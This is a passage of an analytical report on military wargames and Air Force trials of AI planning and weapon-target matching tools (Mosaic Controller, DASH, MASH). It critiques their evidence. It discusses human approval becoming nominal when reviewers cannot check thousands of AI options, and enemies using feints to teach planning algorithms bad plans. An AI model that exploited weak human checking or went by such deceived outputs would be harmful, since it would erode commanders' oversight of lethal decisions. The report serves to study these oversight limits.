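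In the simulation, the people in a neutral White cell did the second half of that job. They read the sensor data, interpreted it and texted summaries to Belanger's team. This is the simplest form of surrogate AI. Designers of theatre-level games have used a computer program instead. Maciuba defended it as a model that had met the requirements for use in analysis, and it let the Army study how a platoon would fight with such an AI before anyone had built one.

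However, a human referee has an advantage over the software they stand in for. People bring common sense to a blurry picture and may wonder why a "tank" has left no tracks, where software might report a tank. They are also slower than software and can't follow forty video feeds at once, so using a referee may have held the platoon back in other ways. The simulation could show that a platoon benefits from good summaries, but it offered no evidence that a machine would write them.

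The designers gave the robots other advantages too. Red's players could see the drones but had no way to shoot them down, though Breaking Defense thought Russia probably would have one. Belanger's team named an area of, say, 100 by 500 metres, and the robots worked out how to get there. The designers based the robots' capabilities on more than 50 proposals in which companies and laboratories described what they believed they could build.

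The concept also required a working network, although the Army had decided in 2017 that its existing tactical network was too vulnerable to jamming and hacking. Maciuba's team had some reason for confidence, since the distances were short, messages could hop from one radio to the next, and robots that drive themselves need less data than ones that stream video to a driver. But the remote-controlled robots in RAND's baseline game had failed because they depended on a vulnerable network.

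### Who should lead such a platoon?

Belanger came away doubting that a new lieutenant, the usual platoon leader, could do the job. A new lieutenant may be good with a game controller but has little tactical experience. Belanger, a captain and Ranger Regiment veteran, asked whether such a platoon should be led by a captain or by a specialist of a kind the Army does not yet have.

The simulation could not answer this, because a captain led the platoon throughout. When the project held its final exercise with real equipment in September 2024, the platoon leader was again a captain, as a caption by Estrada (2024), in *Ground Vehicle Robotics Teams Augment Platoons at Fort Moore*, records. (Fort Moore was then the name of Fort Benning.)

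The same lab came closer to a suitable test in July 2020, in a separate simulation of robotic combat vehicles. Fisher (2020), in *To help develop robotic combat vehicle, experts at Fort Benning run futuristic...*, describes how soldiers spent three weeks fighting dozens of battles with and without robots. The lab counted losses on both sides and asked the soldiers questions such as whether they had done better with two robots or four. The visiting soldiers had to play the jobs they held in real life. Under that rule, a serving lieutenant would have played Belanger's role in the 10X simulation.

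In February 2026, Fort Benning was running a three-week pilot course for leaders of units with robots. According to the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, the course is for people returning to companies, battalions or brigades likely to have such units, and its first week ends with students planning as a company commander. This suggests the Army expects leaders above the platoon to do much of the thinking.

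### Real trucks at Fort Bragg

The Army had planned a live demonstration of the 10X technology for 2020 but put it on hold, Army Times (2021) reported. The larger trials of 2026 are part of other projects and focus on breaching, which means opening a path through mines, wire and trenches under enemy fire.

From 17 to 28 August 2026, the 20th Engineer Brigade ran Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) describes soldiers drawing routes on a screen and sending self-driving trucks along them to clear obstacles. ("Attritable" means cheap enough to lose.) Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) reports that the trucks were ordinary Ford F-250 pickups that a contractor had toughened and fitted with sensors. One truck placed an explosive line charge,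 which then went off. Drones took off one after another from a small shipping container.

Fort Benning's assumption that a soldier can send a robot vehicle somewhere without steering it looks much more reasonable after these trials. A real truck can now do this, at least on a range and along a route that the soldier has drawn. The robots in the simulation had the harder task of choosing their own route.

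The assumption that Red can't shoot down drones has held up less well. One of the pickups carried a shotgun turret that tracks drones by sight and sound, and Axios' reporter watched it destroy two flying targets. According to Tom's Hardware's *Self-driving Ford F-250 truck with shotgun-equipped drone-killing turret...*, the weapon has a range of 10 to 100 metres, so it could protect a truck from a diving drone but not from one watching from a kilometre away. An enemy with similar guns would therefore threaten Belanger's attack drones more than the scouts.

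A person had to authorise the turret's fire, so its use at Fort Bragg has little bearing on RAND's AI game, in which the vehicles chose and attacked targets by themselves. A DARPA experiment is closer to the game. In it, four robotic ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

Software at Fort Bragg also did a small part of the White cell's old job. A contractor's team used algorithms to find hidden mines in aerial pictures. This is a far narrower task than summarising a battle, and people were still going through the images as well.

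Neither Allums nor Axios mentions jamming or an enemy team that tried to stop the trucks, so the trials do not test the weakness that mattered most in RAND's baseline game. The trials also used only a few trucks on a range, so they cannot confirm the Fort Benning result, which came from dozens of robots under one AI. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) cites two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, who argue that autonomy changes how a brigade fights only once the brigade has enough machines doing enough different jobs.

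### One operator for each drone

An exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026 gives a better idea of how many people the robots still need. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) describes how a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division attacked a mock enemy position with robots while its infantry waited in reserve. The brigade began with a simulated strike on the enemy's jammers. It then sent in five waves of five drones, some carrying munitions and others smoke, followed by two ground robots with explosive charges to open a way through the wire and mines.

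Attacking the jammers first is a sensible response to the problem RAND's players faced. But the strike was simulated, so the exercise shows how a commander would deal with jamming, not whether the strike would work. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade, considered the breach a success but said the ground robots needed to be sturdier so they would not get stuck.

Each drone needed its own operator. When one soldier tried to fly three, it "didn't work that well", Bell said, although a company from the brigade later managed three to five with fewer problems. Bell wants one soldier to control up to 30 drones.

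The ratio of robots to operators matters for the Fort Benning platoon, which had 40 soldiers and about as many robots. With one operator per robot, the whole platoon would be watching screens and nobody would be left to fight on foot. The platoon would need only eight operators if each controlled five robots, and two if each controlled twenty. The simulated AI cloud removed this problem.

Bell's drones cost about $750 each without extras such as night vision, and Bell thinks of them as something like artillery shells. At that price, Keller's worry about robots too precious to lose hardly applies, and commanders can use the drones as bait as freely as RAND's players did. The price of the drones doesn't settle whether Keller's worry applies to the ground robots.

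The Army is also trying to remove the line-of-sight restriction. Oliverio reports that in July 2026 it chose four companies for a programme to build breaching robots that soldiers can control from beyond line of sight while the enemy watches and fires at them. It plans to assess a unit with these robots in early 2027.

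## A machine that assigns forces across a theatre: the Mosaic wargames

In the Fort Benning simulation, referees stood in for an AI that served a single platoon. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a US research institute, applied the idea at the operational level, with ships, aircraft and ground troops spread across a region. It ran three wargames for DARPA in which a computer program stood in for the AI. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) reports that the teams with the program planned faster and attacked in more places at once than a conventional team, and that in the hardest game only they reached their objective. The rules and the make-up of the teams probably contributed a good deal to that success.

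### Many small units in place of a few large ones

A destroyer carries radar, a command centre and missiles in one hull. Its crew can find a target, decide to attack and fire without help, but the ship costs so much that a navy owns few of them and has to protect each one. Mosaic warfare, DARPA's name for the alternative, spreads these functions over many cheaper units, some crewed and some uncrewed. One drone carries a sensor, another carries a jammer, and a small uncrewed vessel carries the missiles. A commander combines them for a task, like tiles in a mosaic, and can rearrange them during the operation.

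The aim is to decide faster and better than the enemy, and to give its headquarters more problems than it can handle. Clark and colleagues contrast this with wearing down the enemy's forces until they can no longer fight. Their proposal would keep most of the existing fleet and army. For the games, they assumed that the Pentagon had spent about $100 billion on small units by 2035, out of a projected procurement budget of $2.3 trillion.

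A staff could not manage such a force by hand, because thirty units can be divided among three tasks in 3³⁰ ways, or about 206 trillion. CSBA proposes "human command and machine control", in which people set the tasks and a machine works out which units should do them.

### From task order to attack

Suppose a commander wants to destroy missile launchers along a stretch of coast. The commander writes a task order giving the place, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and adds an estimate of the enemy's strength. The control system lists the units it can reach by radio, and the commander decides which of them the system may use.

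The system then sends the task to those units, and each replies with a "bid" that gives its distance from the target, its capabilities and its condition. A drone 20 kilometres away makes a better bid than one with the same camera 200 kilometres away. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-sharing app, which looks for a driver with a suitable car who can arrive soon. DARPA has since developed real software that works in a similar way. Its *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs* describes a "Capability Marketplace" that uses methods from e-commerce. The US Air Force tried the software in a 2020 demonstration with live aircraft and ships, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020).

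The system assembles one or more courses of action from the bids and simulates how each might turn out. A course of action specifies the units, tactics and movements for every task. The commander picks one, or changes the task order and runs the system again. Because the system can go through far more combinations than a staff can, it may propose a plan that no officer would have considered. Clark and colleagues see an advantage in this even when the unusual plan has a lower estimated chance of success, because the enemy would not expect it.

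Staff officers send out the orders, or the system does so itself once commanders trust it. If jamming cuts some units off, they carry on with the task. They avoid getting in each other's way by using their own sensors and predictions of what the other units are doing. They report when they have finished, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of a new enemy force.

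In this process, a person chooses the task, the machine chooses the units, and an uncrewed unit may use its own software to recognise the individual launcher. The machine's choice of units therefore also affects target selection, because it determines which sensor and recognition software will examine the coast, and so how likely the force is to mistake a fuel truck for a launcher. A commander who approves a plan with dozens of units will probably not check each one for that risk.

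### Command that follows the radio links

Armed forces normally decide who commands whom and then build a radio network to connect them. An enemy who jams the network breaks the chain of command. Clark and colleagues propose the reverse, which they call Context-Centric C3 (command, control and communications). The control system detects which units can still talk to each other and places each connected group under a commander who can reach it.

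In a hypothetical case, jamming splits a force of sixty units into groups of thirty, twenty and ten. The general is with the largest group, a frigate captain takes over the group of twenty, and a lieutenant on an island takes over the group of ten. Each has a copy of the control system, which plans with whatever units it can reach. Whenever a link returns, the copies exchange data so that two groups do not attack the same radar. The system also tries to keep related tasks under one commander, because two commanders who cannot talk may set conflicting priorities.

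In *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Walton later suggested giving command to the qualified person whose point in the network has the most connections. A captain might thus command twenty units because of where the captain's radio was. This is a demanding form of mission command. According to the 2020 report, the software will make it possible for "very junior leaders with minimal staff".

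Spreading command among many people does not necessarily make their decisions independent. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* asks whether an army whose commanders all rely on AI has centralised its decisions again in "an imperfect model". In the invented case, three officers lead three groups, but a fault in their shared software would give all three the same bad advice. An enemy who learned how the software plans could also anticipate all three.

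### The Controller

No such control system existed, so CSBA wrote a simple substitute called the Controller. *Mosaic wargame series* (OR/MS Today, 2019), which Clark, Patt and Schramm wrote while the games were still going on, says the Controller was not a true AI. They had first considered having a person imitate the AI. The purpose was to learn what commanders would want from such a machine, and they expected to learn some of this from the Controller's shortcomings.

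Players typed in their task orders and used sliders to set the importance of each task. They could also change their estimate of the enemy, their preference for crewed or uncrewed units, and the amount of reconnaissance to include. The Controller then offered three courses of action. For each task, its screen showed the assigned units and a graph of how the battle might go. It also scored the whole plan with a single number, the figure of merit.

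The designers soon gave up on calculating the best possible plan. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) helps explain why by proving that one version of the problem of dividing a force among several battles is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The Controller instead rated how well each unit matched the commander's wishes and searched for good combinations with a genetic algorithm, a kind of trial and selection. It always produced a workable plan, though not necessarily the best one. The 2020 report describes the program as an auction that filled tasks in order of priority, so the designers may have changed it between games.

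### Lanchester's equations and the price of a slow decision

The figure of merit drew on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. They describe a battle in which each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many opponents are shooting at it:

dB/dt = −rR  and  dR/dt = −bB

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting. b is the rate at which one Blue unit destroys Red units, and r is the rate at which one Red unit destroys Blue units. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives bB dB = rR dR. Integrating shows that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, Red reaches zero first and Blue wins.

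A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". If 100 Blue units fight 80 equally effective Red units, the ratio of their strengths is 100² to 80², or 10,000 to 6,400. Blue wins with 60 units left, because the difference of 3,600 is the square of 60.

The designers added a time penalty to encourage quick decisions. The longer a team took to choose a course of action, the less effective its units became. Most teams chose quickly, but the penalty reached 40 per cent in some cases. In the illustration, a 40 per cent penalty reduces Blue's strength to 0.6 × 10,000, or 6,000, against Red's 6,400, so Blue loses and Red has 20 units left. Any penalty above 36 per cent would reverse the result. In a few battles in the actual games, the slower force lost despite having more and better units.

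### Three games set in 2035

In the first game, a US task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against rebels who had great-power backing. In the second, it confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbours, and had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and recover nuclear material. The third and hardest game was set within a larger war across the Indian Ocean. Red had radars, air defences, combat aircraft and long-range missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, with ships and submarines offshore, and Blue had to weaken this network.

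Two Blue teams played each scenario separately. The Traditional team had the forces the Pentagon intended to buy. It planned in the usual way and organised itself as it liked. The Mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells. The command cell set the strategy and assigned the larger ships and aircraft. Each planning cell had a third of the small units and used the Controller. CSBA gave the two teams forces of roughly equal overall capability.

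Red had no players. It followed a script, which the White cell could change in response to what Blue did. Each turn covered two to six hours of the imagined war, and each team took its turns at its own pace. The White cell calculated the results with a deterministic model, without dice, so that it could later rerun a turn with a different choice and compare the outcomes.

CSBA also assumed that engineers had solved the problems of supply, communications, machine control and autonomous vehicles. The small units were expendable once they arrived. The fighting lasted less than a month and extended over no more than 300 nautical miles. Red could jam radios but, unlike in RAND's baseline game, could not cut a force off completely. At least one unit in each Mosaic force could still hear from its commander from time to time, and all the units could exchange data.

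| Measure | Mosaic teams | Traditional team |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the forces sent on each task | Much higher | Lower |
| Actions at the same time | More | Fewer, but closer in the third game |
| Time to plan | Shorter and more consistent | Longer and more varied |
| Overmatch in the third game | Varied to suit the strategy | Low at first, then higher in one place at a time |
| Losses in the third game | More units, under a third of the cost | Fewer units, but expensive ones |
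| Objective of the third game | Reached after two of three phases | Not reached |

Complexity here means the number of ways Blue could link a sensor, a command post and a weapon. Four sensors, three command posts and five weapons make 60 possible chains. CSBA took the natural logarithm of that number, so this group would score 4.1, while a lone ship that does all three jobs itself would score zero. A force of many small units will nearly always do well on this measure. Complexity was meant to confuse the enemy's commanders, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a scripted Red could not show whether it did.

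Overmatch is the ratio of Blue's effectiveness to Red's in a given fight. In the third game, both teams began by attacking Red in many places at once. The Mosaic team accepted low overmatch, and so heavier losses, because it was mostly losing small uncrewed units. It then concentrated on the main missile sites with much higher overmatch, and spread out again to stop Red from recovering. The Traditional team could not sustain its early losses, so it switched to attacking one objective after another and was still trying to weaken the long-range launchers in the final phase.

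The gap in simultaneous actions narrowed in the third game because returning players on the Traditional team had learned to leave the details to subordinate crews, who worked under mission command. This gave the team more time for the overall plan. When losses mounted, the team felt it had to plan tactics in detail again, and its fifth turn took so long that there was no time to plan a sixth.

### Why the players trusted the Controller

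The designers had expected resistance and made plans in case the players revolted, so they were "greatly surprised" at how readily the teams took the Controller's advice. Some players credited the Controller with features and qualities that its builders had not put in.

The rules encouraged this acceptance. A player who disliked all three courses of action could not write a fourth, and had to change the task order and run the Controller again. CSBA wanted to stop officers from falling back on familiar plans, and the rule probably achieved that, but it also removed the most natural way to disagree. Players concentrated on the figure of merit when choosing among the three, although it did not truly measure what a force could do. An article in War on the Rocks warns that models of untested systems create "an illusion of precision", and the figure of merit, a single score for a battle between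 imaginary forces, is a good example.

When a plan contained an unfamiliar mix of units, players asked what each unit was for, how the force would move and which radio links the plan needed. The Controller could not provide that much detail. Players gained some understanding of how it worked by changing their inputs and watching the plans change, and Clark and colleagues believe this strengthened the players' trust in it.

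CSBA hypothesized that commanders could come to trust such a machine, and the games show that people will accept its plans. But trust is only useful if it falls when the advice is bad, and the games had no good way to test whether it would. The Controller used the players' estimate of the enemy, while the White cell's model used accurate information, so a plan could fail because a player had underestimated Red. The Controller could hardly be wrong about how combat works, because the White cell judged combat by much the same ideas. A real planning program might fail to account for fuel or miscalculate the effect of jamming, and the players would have to notice. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College game in which a language model's plan did not account for limits on resources, and a player still defended it after the team had found the flaw.

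A capable enemy would also try to mislead the machine. In later work, Clark and colleagues point out that an enemy could use feints and probes to teach an unsupervised algorithm to prefer plans that would normally fail. For example, it could let several drone attacks from the north succeed and then wait there with its best air defences. Red's script in the CSBA games included no such deception.

### Advantages built into the games

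DARPA had developed the concept, paid for the study and helped to guide it. That is common in defence research, and nothing suggests that anyone falsified a result. But *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), by a working group of experienced game designers, had warned that games can mislead when sponsors think they already know the answer. Among other safeguards, the group wanted an independent review board and a Red team able to defeat the concept under test, and even suggested that the sponsor play Red. In the CSBA games, the people who developed the concept also built the Controller and wrote the report, and nobody played Red.

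The teams differed in too many ways for a clean comparison. The Mosaic team had different forces, a different command process and planning software, and its three planning cells together had more people than the Traditional team. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019) reports that designers at a conference listed giving one side more players as one way to imitate an AI without building one. CSBA added players for a different reason, to let more participants try the process, but the effect could have been similar. Clark and colleagues concede that the extra people may have helped the Mosaic team plan more actions, but add that the Traditional team may have gained some efficiency from having fewer people to coordinate.

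CSBA also accepts that the Traditional team might have planned faster with a modelling tool, but argues that it would still have had to choose units and tactics by hand. That reply is weak, because CSBA's diagram of the command process includes destroyers and tankers among the units that could receive tasks, so a Controller could presumably have assigned the Traditional team's ships too. Two more teams, one with traditional forces and a Controller and one with Mosaic forces and no Controller, would have shown how much the forces and the Controller each contributed.

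The time penalty is the clearest example of the designers building a result into the game. A Mosaic cell received what players called "85 percent solutions" and only had to choose and adjust, while the Traditional team had to build its plan from scratch. If the penalty applied to both, the Controller's users fought better simply because they had less work to do. The OR/MS Today article does not explain whether or how the penalty applied to the Traditional team.

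Delay matters in war because a launcher may drive away while the staff debates. But the penalty for delay made every unit less effective, whether or not its target could move, and the rule gave no credit for mistakes that a slower team might catch. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) raises another problem with speed. If machines make decisions faster than people can follow, commanders lose track of the situation and no longer know enough to bear moral responsibility for what happens. The paper recommends extensive practice before a war, so that commanders learn the range of decisions their systems may make.

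Lanchester's square law can favour small units too. Suppose Blue replaces 50 units with 100 that each have half the firepower. Its total firepower is unchanged, but its strength under the law doubles, from 50² = 2,500 to 0.5 × 100² = 5,000. Red still destroys the same number of units per hour, but each loss now removes only half as much of Blue's firepower. If the small units are also twice as easy to destroy, the advantage disappears. Much therefore depends on how tough the designers made the small units, and Clark and colleagues describe the characteristics that the Controller used as "extremely simplified".

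They generally defend the games as a first look at an untried idea. They report the benefits "with significant caveats" and say that doing without a live Red let them concentrate on the force and its command process. They recommend further games with a live Red, including one with its own Mosaic force. That is reasonable for an exploratory study, but it gives little support to their stronger claim that a Mosaic force's speed and complexity could overwhelm an enemy's decision-making.

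### A check from game theory

*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies the division of forces into small units, without a Controller or a time penalty. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield normally wins it.

An invented example shows why the size of units matters. Red and Blue each have a total strength of six and fight over three battlefields. Red has two units of strength three, and Blue has six of strength one. Blue sends four units to a battlefield it picks at random and one to each of the others. If Red sends its two units to different battlefields, it leaves the third empty. Blue then wins two of the three battlefields unless its four units went to the empty one, which happens one time in three. If Red sends both units to the same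 battlefield, Blue wins the other two.

The RAND team found that this kind of advantage shrinks as the forces grow. This makes sense, because a side with hundreds of large units can also divide them finely. But the advantage persisted at any size when battlefields required several different capabilities. The analysis makes the basic idea of Mosaic warfare more credible than the CSBA games do on their own, though it can't show whether people could control such a force, because it leaves out radios, supplies and commanders.

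### Live opponents at Marine Corps University

Two other series of games did have people playing Red. In *Mosaic Warfare*, an article with the same title as CSBA's report, Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019) describe games with students at Marine Corps University. Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA, and he and Jensen urge the armed forces to speed up work on the concept, so their article also reflects the sponsor's interest.

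In the first series, a Marine battalion had to delay a Red brigade that outnumbered it five to one. Six teams played with a conventional battalion, and six more played with a Mosaic force of comparable combat power in which half the systems were uncrewed. Every game had new players on both sides, so practice cannot explain the difference as easily as it can at Fort Benning. Each time, the Mosaic players sent drones and loitering munitions ahead to surround Red and attack in pulses. Red lost important equipment, and its formation broke into pieces that Blue could defeat separately. Jensen and Paschkewitz do not say how long either force delayed Red, so it is hard to judge how much better the Mosaic force did.

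The second series was a tournament of 30 one-hour games over a city. Each team of two to five officers commanded a company with drones, jammers and radio relays. The teams used ULTRA, a virtual battlefield that DARPA built for games against a human opponent, according to DARPA's *PROTEUS Transitions to Marine Corps Warfighting Lab* (2021). Their prototype planning software gave far less help than CSBA's Controller.

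The extra systems tended to overwhelm these small command teams. Most players had never had to think about radio signals, and even a simplified display of them was often too much. Teams that could not use the new equipment well went back to conventional tactics and lost many troops fighting for buildings. Successful teams kept their plans simple, usually advancing along only two routes, and typically included an officer who specialised in communications or electronic warfare.

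This is a serious problem for a concept that relies on junior leaders with hardly any staff. Jensen and Paschkewitz respond that the armed forces need to train and recruit people differently, and that small units will need AI to help them manage so many systems. Paschkewitz said in 2021 that DARPA's automated aids for radio and supply planning let Marines "focus on the art of war". The tournament supports the view that small units need such help, but the officers found even the early tools hard to use.

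Playing against live opponents also showed that attempts to confuse the enemy can fail if the enemy misreads them. The best deception in the final matches was to imitate a headquarters' radio traffic so that Red could not find the real command post. But several teams prepared elaborate decoys and feints that failed because Red's players did not understand the signals or reported them wrongly. CSBA's complexity score counts every additional way of combining Blue's units as a further problem for the enemy, including combinations that the enemy would not notice and so would not be confused by.

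## AI tools that match weapons to targets, and smaller staffs

CSBA had to write a stand-in for its planning machine. Since 2025, the US Air Force has been testing real software for parts of that job in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The software drafts plans much faster than people do, and in one trial the best tool's plans were also sounder. It is far less clear whether the people who approve such plans can spot the bad ones.

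### Choosing a weapon for a given target

Each DASH lasts two weeks and focuses on a small part of command and control, which the Air Force has divided into 52 decisions. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the second trial, DASH 2, in July 2025. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software for a task called "match effectors", which means finding the best available effector for a target that somebody has already identified. An effector is anything that can act on a target, usually a weapon but sometimes a jammer or a cyber tool. In the theatre headquarters described earlier, specialists do this matching once the commander has approved a target.

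Suppose the target is a rocket launcher. An aircraft with a suitable bomb may be forty minutes away, a destroyer may need its last missiles to defend itself, and cloud may rule out a heat-seeking weapon. A strike also tends to need more than a weapon. Air battle managers direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. One of those in the trial, Captain Steven Mohan, described having to find a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link.

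The programmers first watched crews match weapons to targets by hand, then built their tools and improved them with the crews' advice. In 45-minute simulated missions, an order to deal with a target appeared on the screen. The software read it and ranked the possible effectors, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose among them. At the end, the Air Force compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, on speed, number of options and quality.

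### Thirty times the options, and the errors

The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the crews working alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department rated the software as accurate as people.

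The Air Force has given several figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, said that it produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. That makes it 120 times faster at delivering a set of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the gain at 400 times, based on plans per second. The officers may have been talking about different tools or timing different parts of the job. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the software's recommendations.

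Claude was also less positive about the software's accuracy, saying its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Claude's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

This is consistent with the claim that the software was as accurate as people. If the software makes errors at the same rate as a crew but offers 30 times as many options, it also offers 30 times as many bad ones. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If a tool produced 6,000 solutions for 20 targets and 70 per cent were valid, 1,800 would be bad, or 90 for each target. At 90 per cent, there would still be 30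 bad ones for each target.

### The trial in which the software made fewer errors

In January 2026, the Air Force reported that the best AI tool in DASH 3, held in September 2025, had beaten people on both speed and errors. DASH 3 set a harder task: crews from the United States, Canada and Britain, and tools from seven teams, had to write whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article from the Air Force's own press office, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid, compared with only 48 per cent of people's plans. The tools took less than a minute to write their plans, and people took about 19 minutes.

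An error here means a plan that failed this test. Henley does not spell out the criteria, but Ohlund listed routes, risk, fuel, time limits and the mix of forces among the factors the software considered. A plan in which the tanker arrives after the bombers have run out of fuel would presumably fail. Weather played only a small part because the simulation could not fully represent it, so the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields and delays manually. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped making the kind of mistake that Claude described after DASH 2.

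The Air Force published no error figures for the weaker tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports only that "at least one" of the tools made fewer errors than people. So the comparison is between the best of several tools and the overall result for people, and the best crew may well have done much better than 48 per cent.

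Ohlund added caveats in an interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship, and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The people forgot or misremembered parts of it, whereas Ohlund said "the computer does not forget". But the company with the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could use them, and in a war somebody would have to keep doing that as new data arrived.

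Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The crews in the trial were overloaded, but crews in a real war would also be under pressure and would meet problems they had not trained for. The trial is therefore good evidence that software can outperform people in those conditions, though it is little guide to how the software would compare with experienced planners doing familiar work.

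### Approving a plan from a list of hundreds

In DASH 2, people supplied the targets and made the final choice, while the software searched for and ranked the options. With 6,000 solutions in an hour, a reviewer has 0.6 seconds for each, so the human who is nominally in the loop has to rely on the ranking. If a battle manager reads only the top five of 300 options, the software has in effect rejected the other 295, and the battle manager won't know whether any of them would have put fewer civilians at risk.

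Ohlund said the tools ranked options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Somebody therefore had to put that intent into a form the software could use, including how much weight to give a faster strike compared with a lower risk to civilians. A commander who approves plans from the top of the list relies on those weights, probably without having seen them.

Judging the value of human approval requires knowing how long people spent checking the options and what share of the bad ones they caught. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the crews' performance and workload in DASH 2, but the published results include neither figure. Faster software saves little time when checking takes up most of it. For example, if a tool takes eight seconds and the reviewer takes five minutes, doubling the tool's speed saves only four seconds.

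Suppose 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations are sound, and the crew catches two-thirds of the bad ones. Out of 100 recommendations, the crew approves 70 sound ones and 10 bad ones, so one in eight of those approved is bad. If the tool is right 97 per cent of the time and the crew catches nothing, only three in a hundred are bad. A better tool can make up for careless checking, as long as it's as accurate in war as it was in Las Vegas. If the enemy finds a way to mislead the tool, a crew that has stopped checking will not notice that its recommendations have got worse.

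Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to keep the uses of AI narrow at first, so that people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. DASH 2 was already testing the limits of that approach by including Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities in its simulations. Battle managers told DefenseScoop that this made them aware of options beyond Air Force equipment, but one, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Options that battle managers would never have thought of are useful for that reason, but they are also the hardest for them to check.

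People may also overrate the software's agreement with their own view. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, reports on an MIT study of AI assistants for decision-makers such as radiologists, which found that an assistant can make people less accurate if they don't realise it is repeating what they already know. The study was not about the military, but the crews and the software in DASH 3 worked from the same documents. If a spreadsheet overstated a missile's range, a crew might choose that missile, see the software recommend it too, and take this as confirmation.

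The crews came to trust the tools, much as the players in CSBA's games had trusted the Controller. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at the start of DASH 3 but by the end considered some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Starting from such a plan is sensible if the crew has time to work on the rest.

### Three tools in a row

In May 2026, the Air Force connected three kinds of AI tool in an experiment called MASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the first tool went through incoming data to identify and categorise objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third wrote courses of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* adds that the first tool also recommended actions to take against a target.

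This goes further than DASH 2, in which the target was given, because the software now does part of the target selection. Mistakes can also build up. If each of the three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A mistake by the first tool may be especially hard to see in the final plan. If that tool labels a fuel truck as a launcher, the second may pick a suitable weapon for destroying launchers, and the third may write a sound plan for delivering it.

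Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack and instead prepares options for a general. The general then chooses from options that software generated and a more junior officer checked.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager in MASH, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the tool it got through five or six. Ohlund's team was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported this, and the week's practice may explain some of the improvement. The same problem affects DASH 1, held in April 2025, in which a US and Canadian staff fought a simulated battle without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that they made decisions seven times faster the second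 time. Practice may explain some of that gain, but hardly all of it.

The latest DASH took place in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026). The article describes scenarios in which the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the battle, and Ohlund spoke of problems that have "no perfect answer". Such problems test judgement better than checking whether the fuel will last does. They also make a figure like 97 per cent harder to produce, because reasonable officers may disagree about which plans are valid. The Air Force has not published speed or error figures for this trial.

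### Three designs for a smaller staff

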